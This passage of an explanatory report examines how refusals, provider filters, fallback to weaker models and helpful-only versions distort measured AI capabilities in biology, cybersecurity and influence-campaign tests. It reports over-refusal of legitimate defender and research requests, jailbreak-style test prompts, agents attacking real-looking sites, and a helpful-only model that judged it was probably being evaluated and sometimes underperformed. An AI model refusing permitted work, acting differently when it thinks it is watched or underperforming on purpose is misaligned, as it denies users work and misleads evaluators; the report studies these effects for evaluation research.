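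Even so, the data don't show whether the filters respond to wording or to subject. A routine task about a toxin also contains the word "toxin", so a filter could be responding to either the word or the topic. The strictest systems also refused up to 62% of the concealed-hazard tasks, which the experts had written to avoid obvious warning terms. The paper suggests that ordinary technical language such as "protein expression" set off the filters. If so, these filters are reacting to a large part of biology rather than to a short list of words. Settling the question would require giving the same system the same task in both plain and alarming language.

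In later results for xAI's Grok 4.6, LatchBio, one of the two companies behind the benchmark, found that nearly all refusals came from the model itself. Grok 4.6 was the only model tested that, in every harness, refused more than half of the concealed-hazard tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones. It sometimes recognized a dangerous sequence despite a false label. LatchBio also reports that earlier versions served under the same name did considerably worse.

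### Single questions put to 52 models

BioSecBench-Refusal covers ten models, all working as agents. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on single questions. They gave each model 542 prompts, ten times each, without tools or jailbreaks. Models should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from the general public, and should answer the other 144.

Refusal rates on the 398 high-risk prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. No open-weight model refused more than 47.1%. Rates also varied between models from the same company, with the older Claude Sonnet 4 refusing only 28.1%. These figures combine provider blocks with model refusals, and a wrong or incomplete answer still counts as an answer. They therefore measure the policy of the whole service and not the model's ability.

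Most models, including GPT-5.5, answered more than 98% of BioTIER's harmless prompts. But on BioSecBench-Refusal, 44% of GPT-5.5's attempts at routine research tasks ended in a block or a refusal. The two sets of prompts differ in content as well as format, since the routine tasks are closer to dual-use research. Still, testing GPT-5.5 on harmless biology questions would have given little warning of how often it would be stopped as a research agent.

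A separate study, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), also found that refusals depend on the provider. It gave 19 models identical research prompts, built from public databases of drug targets and pathogen proteins, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's interface than through the others, but this estimate is very uncertain (roughly 6 to 78 times after allowing for the small number of models). The same policy code appeared in 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals. *RefusalBench* therefore attributes the effect to the route by which users reach the models rather than to the models' parameters.

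### The same model name on a different day

Providers can change a filter without changing the model or its name. Marshall and colleagues first tested four leading models in May 2026 and repeated the test on July 2, with identical prompts and grading:

| Model | High-risk prompts refused, May | High-risk prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
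| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

None of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals in May were provider blocks, but almost all of them were in July. Google had evidently added a filter that stopped requests before the model could refuse them. Liu and colleagues saw no substantial refusals from Gemini 3.1 Pro on ABC-Bench, but the same test might have given a different result after the change.

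Providers can also loosen their filters. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocks for Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Virology and toxicology remained restricted. A knowledge test run in July and an agentic task run in September could therefore give different results because of the filter alone, even if both used the same model.

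### How a filter changes the measured gap

A filter that responds to wording is likely to block prompts most often on a knowledge test about dangerous subjects, because each question names its subject. The same filter may let through an agentic task whose hazard is in a data file. In that case, the filter lowers the knowledge score but not the agentic score, and the measured gap is too small. BioTIER suggests that this effect depends on the provider. Anthropic's models refused conceptual questions more often than other companies' models, and knowledge tests contain many such questions.

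Long tasks can have the opposite effect, because a filter may check every exchange between the agent and the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test of turning software flaws into working attacks, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. If the chance of a flag were the same at every turn, it would be about 4% per turn, so a filter that strict would stop only about one in 25 single-turn questions.

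The chance probably isn't constant, since an attack becomes more obvious as the work proceeds. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter is also designed to track this progression. Its first stage monitors the model's internal activations, and a separate language model then examines whatever that stage flags. Anthropic gave extra weight to long agentic tasks when training the filter. So it may not fit the conclusion Wintermute and colleagues drew from biology tasks and earlier models, that filters respond to surface wording.

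In either case, a test run through a public service measures the model and the filter together. Developers can avoid this by testing versions without safeguards, but outside researchers usually can't.

### When a weaker model answers instead

Testers can count open blocks, but a block is harder to detect when another model answers instead, as can happen with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed and which Anthropic offers only to vetted organizations. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer it. The tester gets a real attempt at the task, and if it fails, Fable 5 appears to lack the ability.

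When a request is flagged in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 takes over automatically and the app notifies the user. The API, which most testers use, blocks flagged requests by default, but developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer them. Okonkwo and colleagues could count Fable 5's refusals on medical questions because those questions came back to them as refusals. In the app, Opus 4.8 would have answered many of the same questions.

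The arithmetic differs from that of a refused item, which earns nothing. If a share *f* of tasks falls back to the weaker model, the stronger model averages *s* on the others, and the tasks that fall back average *w*, then

score with fallback = (1 − *f*) × *s* + *f* × *w*

The loss depends on how much worse the weaker model is at the flagged tasks. On an easy test, the two models may do equally well, so the fallback will barely change the score. On a task that only the stronger model can do, the score will reflect almost none of that model's ability.

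Two tests illustrate the difference. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Many of them set off Fable 5's filters, even though the set isn't a test of dangerous knowledge. In the Firefox test, an agent must turn known browser crashes into working attacks.

| Treatment of flagged requests | GPQA Diamond | Firefox test | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off (Mythos 5) | 94.1% | 88.4% | +6 |
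| Opus 4.8 answers | 93.2% | about 9% | about +84 |
| Blocked and counted as failures | 55.6% | about 0% | about +56 |

The two GPQA scores for Fable 5 come from the testing company Vals AI and were reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. The Firefox scores in the lower two rows are estimates. Anthropic published no Firefox result for Fable 5, but it reports that the filters fired consistently on all its cybersecurity tests. As a result, it says, Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8, which scored 8.8%. The zero is based on Anthropic's statement in its launch announcement that Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks when flagged requests were blocked.

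With fallback, the model appears to know a great deal but to be almost incapable of acting on it. With the safeguards off, the same model scores nearly as well on the Firefox test as on the questions. Fallback produces a larger gap between the two scores than open blocking does, because Opus 4.8 restores the knowledge score but not the agentic one. The second row shows no refusals, so someone who saw only that row wouldn't know to correct for them.

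### What Anthropic reports about the effect on scores

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, filters trigger in fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions on average. That average covers all kinds of use, so the rate on a particular test can be far higher. The system card marks which configuration each test used, and a note to its summary table attributes Fable 5's slightly lower scores on some tests to fallback.

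The filters have little effect on scores when they seldom trigger. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. The difference was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of ordinary command-line tasks, where Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a filter triggered and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task.

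Fallback seems to have lowered Fable 5's score more than the models' average scores would predict. If the flagged attempts had been typical and Opus 4.8 had performed on them as it did on the whole test, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%. It scored 84.3%, which implies that the flagged attempts averaged about 18 points less than Mythos 5 would have scored on them. Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by only about five points overall. Mythos 5 may have an unusually large lead on the flagged tasks, or Opus 4.8 may have done worse because it took over midway. Some of the difference could also be chance, since scores from 445 attempts per model can easily vary by a couple of points.

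Anthropic didn't publish separate scores for attempts with and without fallback, so the Terminal-Bench figures alone can only place Fable 5's own ability between 63% and 100%. The lower figure assumes that Opus 4.8 completed every flagged attempt and that Fable 5 would have failed them all.

Anthropic gave no Fable 5 score for one test, ProgramBench. In this test, an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled form, which is a kind of work that the cybersecurity filters block. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, depending on how many working sessions it was allowed.

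The successors to these models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are also a single model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the newer cybersecurity filters produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. They still affect ordinary work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports a footnote in which Anthropic attributes a 5.1-point gap between the two models on Terminal-Bench to cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the versions released in November are again a single model with different safeguards.

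### Finding fallback in the records

Outside testers handled Fable 5's fallback in different ways. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combination of ten tests, found that about 8% of tasks went to Opus 4.8. It included those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one set of scores with fallback and another that counted refusals as failures. Counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond.

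Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agentic tasks, reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 did alone, 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall. This separation is the most informative of the three approaches, but the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The paper also reported that about 35% of tasks were refused, which would give an overall rate of about 21%. The reported 22.0% implies that Opus 4.8 took over on only about 15% of tasks.

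To separate the tasks, testers need more than the agent's answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, records a switch of models as an event in its log but doesn't mention it in the answer. A search for apologies or refusals would find nothing, and even a person reading the agent's messages could think Fable 5 did the whole run.

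## Security agents: cases where refusals explain little of the failure

Claude Fable 5 lost nearly all of its score on offensive security tests to provider filters, but other security agents have failed without any block or refusal. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four open-weight models with derivatives that other developers had modified to refuse less. If refusals had held the original models back, the derivatives should have done better on security tasks and about equally well on ordinary programming. None of the four pairs fits that pattern.

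### Thirty authorized tasks

The agents worked only on small programs written for the test, inside a sandbox (an isolated environment). There were six tasks of each of five kinds: locating a flaw, checking whether an attacker could reach it, showing that it could be triggered, confirming that a patch blocked it, and writing a report for the people who would fix it. Every model had the same tools and limits. An automatic check decided whether a run succeeded, and each failed run got one of 14 labels, which separate refusals from errors in using tools or in locating, validating or reporting the flaw.

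Each model tried every task five times, making 150 runs. As a control, the models also did 20 ordinary programming tasks five times each, such as diagnosing a failed test or repairing a short function. These are the shares of runs that succeeded, with the paper's two sets of controls combined:

| Model | Security tasks, original | Security tasks, derivative | Ordinary programming, original | Ordinary programming, derivative |
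|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1% | 0% |

Refusals can't explain the original Gemma models' low scores on the security tasks, because neither model refused any of them. The paper doesn't report refusal rates for the Qwen and Llama pairs.

David and Gervais also tested the original Gemma 4 31B with a prompt stating that the work was authorized and, separately, with a jailbreak-style prompt. The model succeeded in none of 150 runs with the first prompt and one of 150 with the second. It had lost no points to refusals, so there were none for either prompt to recover.

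In the KU Leuven experiments, the same model, Gemma-4-31B, refused 67.3% of AgentHarm's openly harmful requests even when told to act. It evidently treated the authorized tasks differently, so its zero refusal rate on them is little evidence of how it would respond to an openly criminal task.

Its failures came later in the work. In one run, it read the right file and wrote a plausible report, but named the wrong function as the source of the flaw. It named the expected function or other program element in 41% of its reports, compared with 81% for the derivative.

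The original Gemma models probably did not make such mistakes on purpose to avoid helping with an attack. They also failed all their ordinary programming runs, where there was no safety reason to fail.

The finding of no refusals is more reliable than the breakdown of the other failures. Two language models reviewed 120 of the Gemma transcripts without seeing the original labels. They agreed with each other on every judgment about refusals, but matched the original label for the main cause of failure only 37% and 47% of the time.

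### Why the derivatives were not generally better

David and Gervais set four conditions for concluding that safety training specifically suppresses security work: the derivative must succeed more often than the original, the original must refuse or hold back more, the losses must come at steps the security work requires, and ordinary programming must not show a comparable gap. Both Gemma pairs fail the last condition, since their derivatives gained about 40 points on ordinary programming and only 11 to 13 on security.

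The original Gemma models' complete failure on simple programming tasks suggests that they worked poorly with the harness. An early version of the harness accepted only tool calls in an exact format, and Gemma 4 31B failed all 50 runs in a subset because of tool errors. Its derivative had tool errors in only one of 50. David and Gervais then made the harness repair the most common errors, which eliminated failures from tool errors. The original still completed none of the 50 runs, while the derivative completed ten. Making the derivative may have changed how the model follows formats or writes up its findings, as well as how often it refuses.

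Modifying a model can damage it, which is one objection to the whole comparison, and this clearly happened with Llama 3.1 8B. Its "abliterated" derivative, whose parameters were edited to suppress internal activity associated with refusals, had tool failures in 124 of 150 security runs, up from 35 for the original. The paper also scores each run from 0 to 5 for whether the agent read the right file and supported its answer with details from it, and the average fell from 2.80 to 0.21. A tester who used this derivative to estimate the original's full ability would have concluded that the original had almost none.

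The Qwen derivative is also abliterated but shows no such collapse. It succeeded in three security runs and the original in eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two had nearly the same average for supporting details.

The objection therefore rules out using the Llama pair to measure how much refusals reduce performance. It doesn't undermine the main counterexample, which doesn't depend on a derivative. The original Gemma models failed almost every security run, and their transcripts contain no refusals. Derivatives would matter only for estimating how much better the models could do, and a helpful-only version made by the original developer is usually a closer match for that purpose.

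The tasks were also too hard for the models. No Gemma version showed that a flaw could be triggered or confirmed that a patch worked, so 12 of the 30 tasks were out of reach whether or not the models refused. These are small open-weight models, so their failures don't show what the strongest models can do.

### Frontier models that seldom refuse to attack websites

More capable models can also have very low refusal rates, even when the target looks real. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find and exploit flaws in websites. They argue that agents should always refuse to attack sites in government, healthcare, power or transport, and every challenge in their benchmark involves one of these.

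The simplest challenges use bare demonstration pages, which in one version appear at the address of a real website. For the realistic challenges, the researchers used a proxy to insert their own detailed vulnerable pages into real websites, so the agent saw an authentic site at its usual address. In the last set, the agent only has to plan an assessment of a real site's existing features and may not attack anything. Each model had five attempts at every challenge.

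| Model | Refused, demonstration pages at a real address | Refused, realistic sites | Refused, planning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 4% |

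On the realistic sites, six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time. The conference abstract of *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* gives the rate as 0% for all six, but in the full paper only three never refused. Open refusals could therefore have lowered each of the six models' raw scores by at most five points. If one of them did badly on these challenges, most of the loss would have to come from other causes.

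The first column shows that the opposite conclusion was easily possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused on every demonstration page but on none of the realistic sites, even though the realistic sites looked more like something it should leave alone. The instructions may partly explain this. When Jones and colleagues asked the models why they had gone ahead on the realistic sites, the most common reasons included explicit authorization and a defined scope. These after-the-fact explanations are weak evidence of what caused the behavior. Still, the claim that frontier models almost never refuse security tasks is true only for particular tasks and instructions.

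Failing to recognize a real site wasn't the main reason for compliance. When shown the first page the agent had fetched from a realistic site, Claude Opus 4.5 judged the site to be a production site 85% of the time, yet it refused none of these challenges.

Nemotron Super 120B is the best example in this study of failure without refusal. It refused only 3% of the demonstration challenges at real addresses, yet it succeeded on only about 2% of the same pages at a local test address, a figure worked out from the paper's combined score. Jones and colleagues attribute its failures, and those of Nova 2 Lite, to poor agentic skills rather than missing knowledge, citing malformed tool calls and runs that ended too early. If they are right, both models know more than they can do. However, the benchmark includes no knowledge test, so they inferred this from the way the runs failed, and a run that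 ends early can also be a soft refusal.

### When models refuse defenders

Refusals do lower scores on other security tests, and they affect some kinds of work much more than others. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B responded to each request in a single reply, without tools. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all were legitimate.

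The refusal rate was 43.8% for securing system configurations, 34.3% for analyzing malware and zero for analyzing logs. The measured gap between the two tests would therefore depend partly on which subjects they cover, as with Claude Opus 4's refusals in biology.

Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The two groups contain different requests from different moments in the competition, though the paper calls them semantically equivalent, and those with attack vocabulary may simply have asked for riskier things. Word choice alone also predicted refusals poorly. A classifier using a numerical representation of the whole request did much better than one using only attack terms and claims of authorization, so the models seem to have responded to more than a few keywords.

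Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were on the defending team or that the exercise was authorized, compared with 11.6% of other requests. To test whether the claim was responsible, the researchers had a language model rewrite refused requests without it, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), an article for Scale AI, where the study was done, presents this as evidence that models treat a claim of authorization as a sign of danger.

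The design is too weak to support that conclusion. If the researchers rewrote only refused requests, the refusal rate among those requests started at 100%, so the 21.8% must describe all the requests that mentioned authorization, including those the models had already answered and nobody rewrote. Under this procedure, the rate could fall but not rise. Models often give different answers to the same request, so some refusals would probably have disappeared if the researchers had resubmitted the original wording. The paper reports no such control.

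Judging by the overall rates, only about 100 to 150 of the 2,390 requests mentioned authorization, so an eight-point drop in the refusal rate means roughly ten requests went from refused to answered. In the paper's one published example, the rewrite also changed the student's stated purpose, so the missing authorization claim isn't the only possible cause.

The method of counting refusals adds more doubt. It searched replies for set phrases, including warnings about misuse, so it would count a complete answer that ended with such a warning as a refusal. In a check of 200 replies, the search flagged 50% as refusals, human reviewers flagged 35%, and the two agreed on 80% of replies. These figures imply that the reviewers disagreed with about 35 of the search's 100 flags. Campbell describes the 12.2% as "outright refusal", but the paper's figure also includes vague or evasive answers.

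The basic finding still holds that these 2024 models refused a noticeable share of legitimate security requests, mostly on subjects close to attack. It would be risky to apply the authorization result to agents, as Campbell and colleagues suggest. Gemma 4 31B refused nothing in the authorized-agent benchmark, with or without a statement of authorization, and in the study of websites, models gave authorization as a reason to comply. For current models, Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 are stronger evidence that safeguards distort security tests.

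### A hardened network with safeguards off

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks). The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one has no planted way in. An agent starts with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems and must gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers.

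AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. If the runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% on this network.

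Besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models' cyber capability as "Critical".

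The two newer models don't show the usual pattern of high knowledge and low action on this range. Their agentic score is 100%, so their score on knowledge questions can't be higher. This result covers only one network and one narrow goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test conditions in detail.

Several of those conditions made the attack easier. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion. AISI turned off one set of Windows security features because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing computers before they could reach protected internal services, but a router error let them skip that step. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or leftover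 old systems, so it's hard to say whether a typical company would be easier or harder to attack. AISI notes that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't represent public use. The report therefore doesn't isolate the safeguards' effect. Measuring that effect would take a second set of runs on the same network with the safeguards on.

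Turning safeguards off for all three models makes it more likely that GPT-5.6 Sol failed because it lacked the ability. How much more likely depends on what "safeguards" covers. In an August 2026 statement about earlier AISI range tests, OpenAI wrote that the institute had disabled the cyber classifiers, which are the filters around the model. Disabling them prevents provider blocks, but the model can still refuse. Sol's zero therefore measures ability alone only if its transcripts contain no refusals. This doesn't affect the newer models' results, because they reached the goal in every run and so lost none to refusals.

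With safeguards on, the ranking could reverse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests aren't agentic tasks, but they can illustrate the problem. On CyScenarioBench, one of three test suites in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate was 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol. If each model refused that benchmark's tasks at its jailbreak-test rate, and refusals were unrelated to difficulty, Astra's raw score would be about 5% and Sol's about 11%. The result could also vary between testers, because OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

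## Helpful-only models in developers' dangerous-capability tests

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on AISI's hardened network was hard to interpret because a model can still refuse after the filters around it are switched off. Developers can remove most of those refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with each model, give the longest record of this practice.

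### Two ways to remove refusals

Filters are separate software, so a company can switch them off without changing the model's parameters. A helpful-only model is trained differently, so its parameters differ from those of the released model. The two models are closely related, but they may differ in more than their willingness to help.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. The researchers first removed safety-related questions and refusals from the examples that teach a model to act as an assistant. They then trained the model to answer every query, using a second model, called a reward model, to score its answers.

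The second step matters because leaving out refusals isn't always enough. In 2026, researchers trained base models, which have had no training as assistants, to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics conversations. Some of these models still often refused harmful requests, presumably because they had learned to refuse from the text they were first trained on.

Developers can also make a helpful-only model by training a finished, safety-trained model to comply. Anthropic hasn't published its method, and its descriptions of the result vary. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic defined helpful-only models as ones with safeguards and "other harmlessness training" removed. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it described the helpful-only version in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having "reduced harmlessness training",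 which leaves room for some refusals.

Developers test helpful-only versions because refusals offer protection only when the model in use is one that refuses. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic warns that a well-resourced state might steal the model's parameters and gain access to its biological abilities without safeguards, in which case the released product's refusal rates would offer little reassurance.

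### "No safeguards", but many refusals

The Mythos 5.1 card uses the word "safeguards" inconsistently. Anthropic writes in the introduction that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities". Yet the model refused 90.3% of malicious requests as a coding agent and 85.7% of malicious computer-use tasks. Anthropic ran both tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the refusals came from the model itself.

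These statements are compatible if "safeguards" in the introduction means filters. Even then, the introduction overstates the case. Elsewhere in the card, Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, its publicly available twin, and in one audit Anthropic ran it with every filter except those for cybersecurity. The card covers four configurations:

| Configuration | Filters | Training to refuse |
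|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, for the public | On | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1, for vetted users | Partly relaxed | Yes |
| Either model in the tests of malicious requests | Production filters off | Yes |
| Helpful-only version | Off | Removed or reduced |

The first three have the same parameters. Only the fourth is a different model.

Someone who took "no safeguards" to mean "no refusals" would mistake a low score on such tasks for a lack of ability.

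A fully trained model can be good enough for a capability test if it rarely refuses the tasks. Mythos 5 scored 88.4% on the Firefox test, so refusals can't have lowered its score by more than 12 points. Anthropic seems to choose which version to test based on the subject. For the Mythos 5.1 card, it reviewed transcripts from Mythos 5.1 itself for automated cybersecurity tests, and from the helpful-only version for biology tests that tend to draw refusals.

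### Which version took the biology tests

For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic tested several safety-trained snapshots (versions saved during training), several helpful-only snapshots and the final models. It compiled every snapshot's scores into a report for the executives and directors involved in the release decision. The public system card gives the final model's results unless otherwise noted.

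Two of the biology tests were agentic tasks in which a model had to plan how to acquire a virus, including designing DNA sequences and laboratory protocols. On the first task, the final models did better than their helpful-only versions. The final Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the best of five attempts, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous capability. If Anthropic had relied on the helpful-only version, it would have reported a lower score, possibly below 0.80, but the card doesn't give that score.

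The final version of Claude Sonnet 4 refused part of the second task, so Anthropic used a helpful-only version for that part. The published score of 0.635 therefore combines results from at least two versions of the model.

It's less clear which version answered the knowledge questions. Anthropic's general rule suggests that the final models did, but the company also writes that it used a helpful-only model in its weapons-related tests, when one was available, to avoid refusals. One test had 33 questions about biological weapons, and both Claude 4 models beat experts on 17 of them. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these questions the models refused. If the final Claude Sonnet 4 took this test and refused any questions, its knowledge score was too low, while its score on the second virology task was protected from refusals. The measured gap between the two scores would then be too small.

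In June 2026, Anthropic used the same version of Mythos 5, an earlier helpful-only snapshot, for both kinds of test. It ran this snapshot on the Virology Capabilities Test, both virology tasks and SecureBio's test of evading DNA screening. It also used the snapshot for expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help, and for trials of how much the model helped people plan an attack. Anthropic used the final Mythos 5 only for the tests on which it expected no refusals: two protein and RNA modeling tasks and an exercise in which biologists planned how to protect crops from an engineered disease.

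The September card is less clear about which snapshot was tested. Anthropic says that "several scores" on the refusal-prone tests come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but doesn't say which scores. According to the chapter's summary, however, all the chapter's evaluations used the final snapshot. So it's uncertain whether the knowledge test and the agentic tasks used the same snapshot.

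| Test | Mythos 5, helpful-only | Mythos 5.1, version unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 56% | 58% |
| Virology task 1 | 77% | 81% |
| Virology task 2 | 91% | 87% |
| Screening evasion, successful designs | 2 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 pathogens |

Mythos 5 scored 21 and 35 points lower on the Virology Capabilities Test than on two of the agentic tests, and 36 points higher than on the third. The same version took all four tests and, by Anthropic's account, rarely held back, so refusals can explain little of the variation in these gaps, and the scoring rules explain more. The Virology Capabilities Test gives no partial credit, while the virology tasks give credit for individual steps. A design must meet every criterion to pass the screening test, and Anthropic thinks the test's automatic grader may reject some valid designs.

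Neither 2026 card gives a biology score for both the helpful-only and final versions. In a footnote to the June card, Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't directly compare the helpful-only Mythos 5 with the final model, but expects their dangerous capabilities to be "broadly similar". Small differences would be hard to detect anyway. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5's score rose from 56% to 59% and Claude Opus 5's fell from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order.

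Small differences can still matter near a threshold. Mythos 5 missed the 0.80 mark on the first virology task by three points, which Anthropic attributes to short answers that skipped steps the grading rewards. The length of a model's answers can easily change late in training, so the final Mythos 5 might have reached the mark. The decision didn't depend on this result, because Anthropic already treated its models as able to help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. The open question in 2026 was whether they could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, and the automated tests for that used the final model.

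Results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, include another exercise with teams of scientists. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The quoted passages don't identify which version of the model the teams used. Anthropic had used the final model for the similar crop-protection exercise in June.

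### The influence-campaign test

The case for testing a helpful-only model is clearest when the released model always refuses the task. Anthropic introduced such a test, on political influence campaigns, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to the online summary *Agentic Influence Campaigns*. The agent works on simulated social media platforms, with tools to create accounts, post and track results. It must keep a campaign going for several simulated weeks despite account bans and limits on posting.

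In one scenario, the agent tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it tries to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest. These are the results for four helpful-only versions in the Mythos 5.1 card:

| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
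|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The fully trained versions refused to engage with either scenario, so they would presumably score at or near zero. Those scores would hide an 11-point difference between Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the first scenario. They would also greatly widen the measured gap between knowledge and agentic performance. For example, if Mythos 5.1 scored 95% on questions about how such campaigns work, the helpful-only version's agentic score of about 92% would leave a gap of about 3 points, while a score of zero from the fully trained version would leave a gap of 95 points.

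However, a median is a poor way to detect leftover refusals. If a model refused three of eight runs, the median would be the average of the two lowest scores among the other five, which could still be high. The card doesn't give the individual scores or a refusal count for this test.

Anthropic compares the results with a threshold it calls Tier 2, which requires a model to run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to be able to win people's trust and change their beliefs over time. Anthropic had judged the helpful-only Opus 5 to be "well below" the capability needed to run an autonomous operation. It placed the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 within the Tier 2 range, although the two models were only 2.5 points apart in the polarization scenario. The card doesn't give a score for the threshold, so readers can't check how much these results contributed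 to the change in judgment.

Anthropic called the Mythos 5.1 result inconclusive. The scores were close to the maximum, so the test could no longer separate models near the threshold, and Claude simulated the people being persuaded. Using a helpful-only model solves neither problem. It can show that an agent is able to carry out the steps of a campaign, but not that real people would believe it.

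### Refusals that survive

Helpful-only models don't always comply fully. In June, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing or holding back on dual-use or harmful biology tasks. In one transcript from the screening test, it questioned whether the task was dangerous, concluded that it was probably in an evaluation, and did the task. In September, Anthropic wrote that the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 "would occasionally refuse or underperform" on a small fraction of such tasks.

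The researchers who trained base models on mathematics also tested several existing helpful-only models. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests, and the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did. Most of the others complied almost every time.

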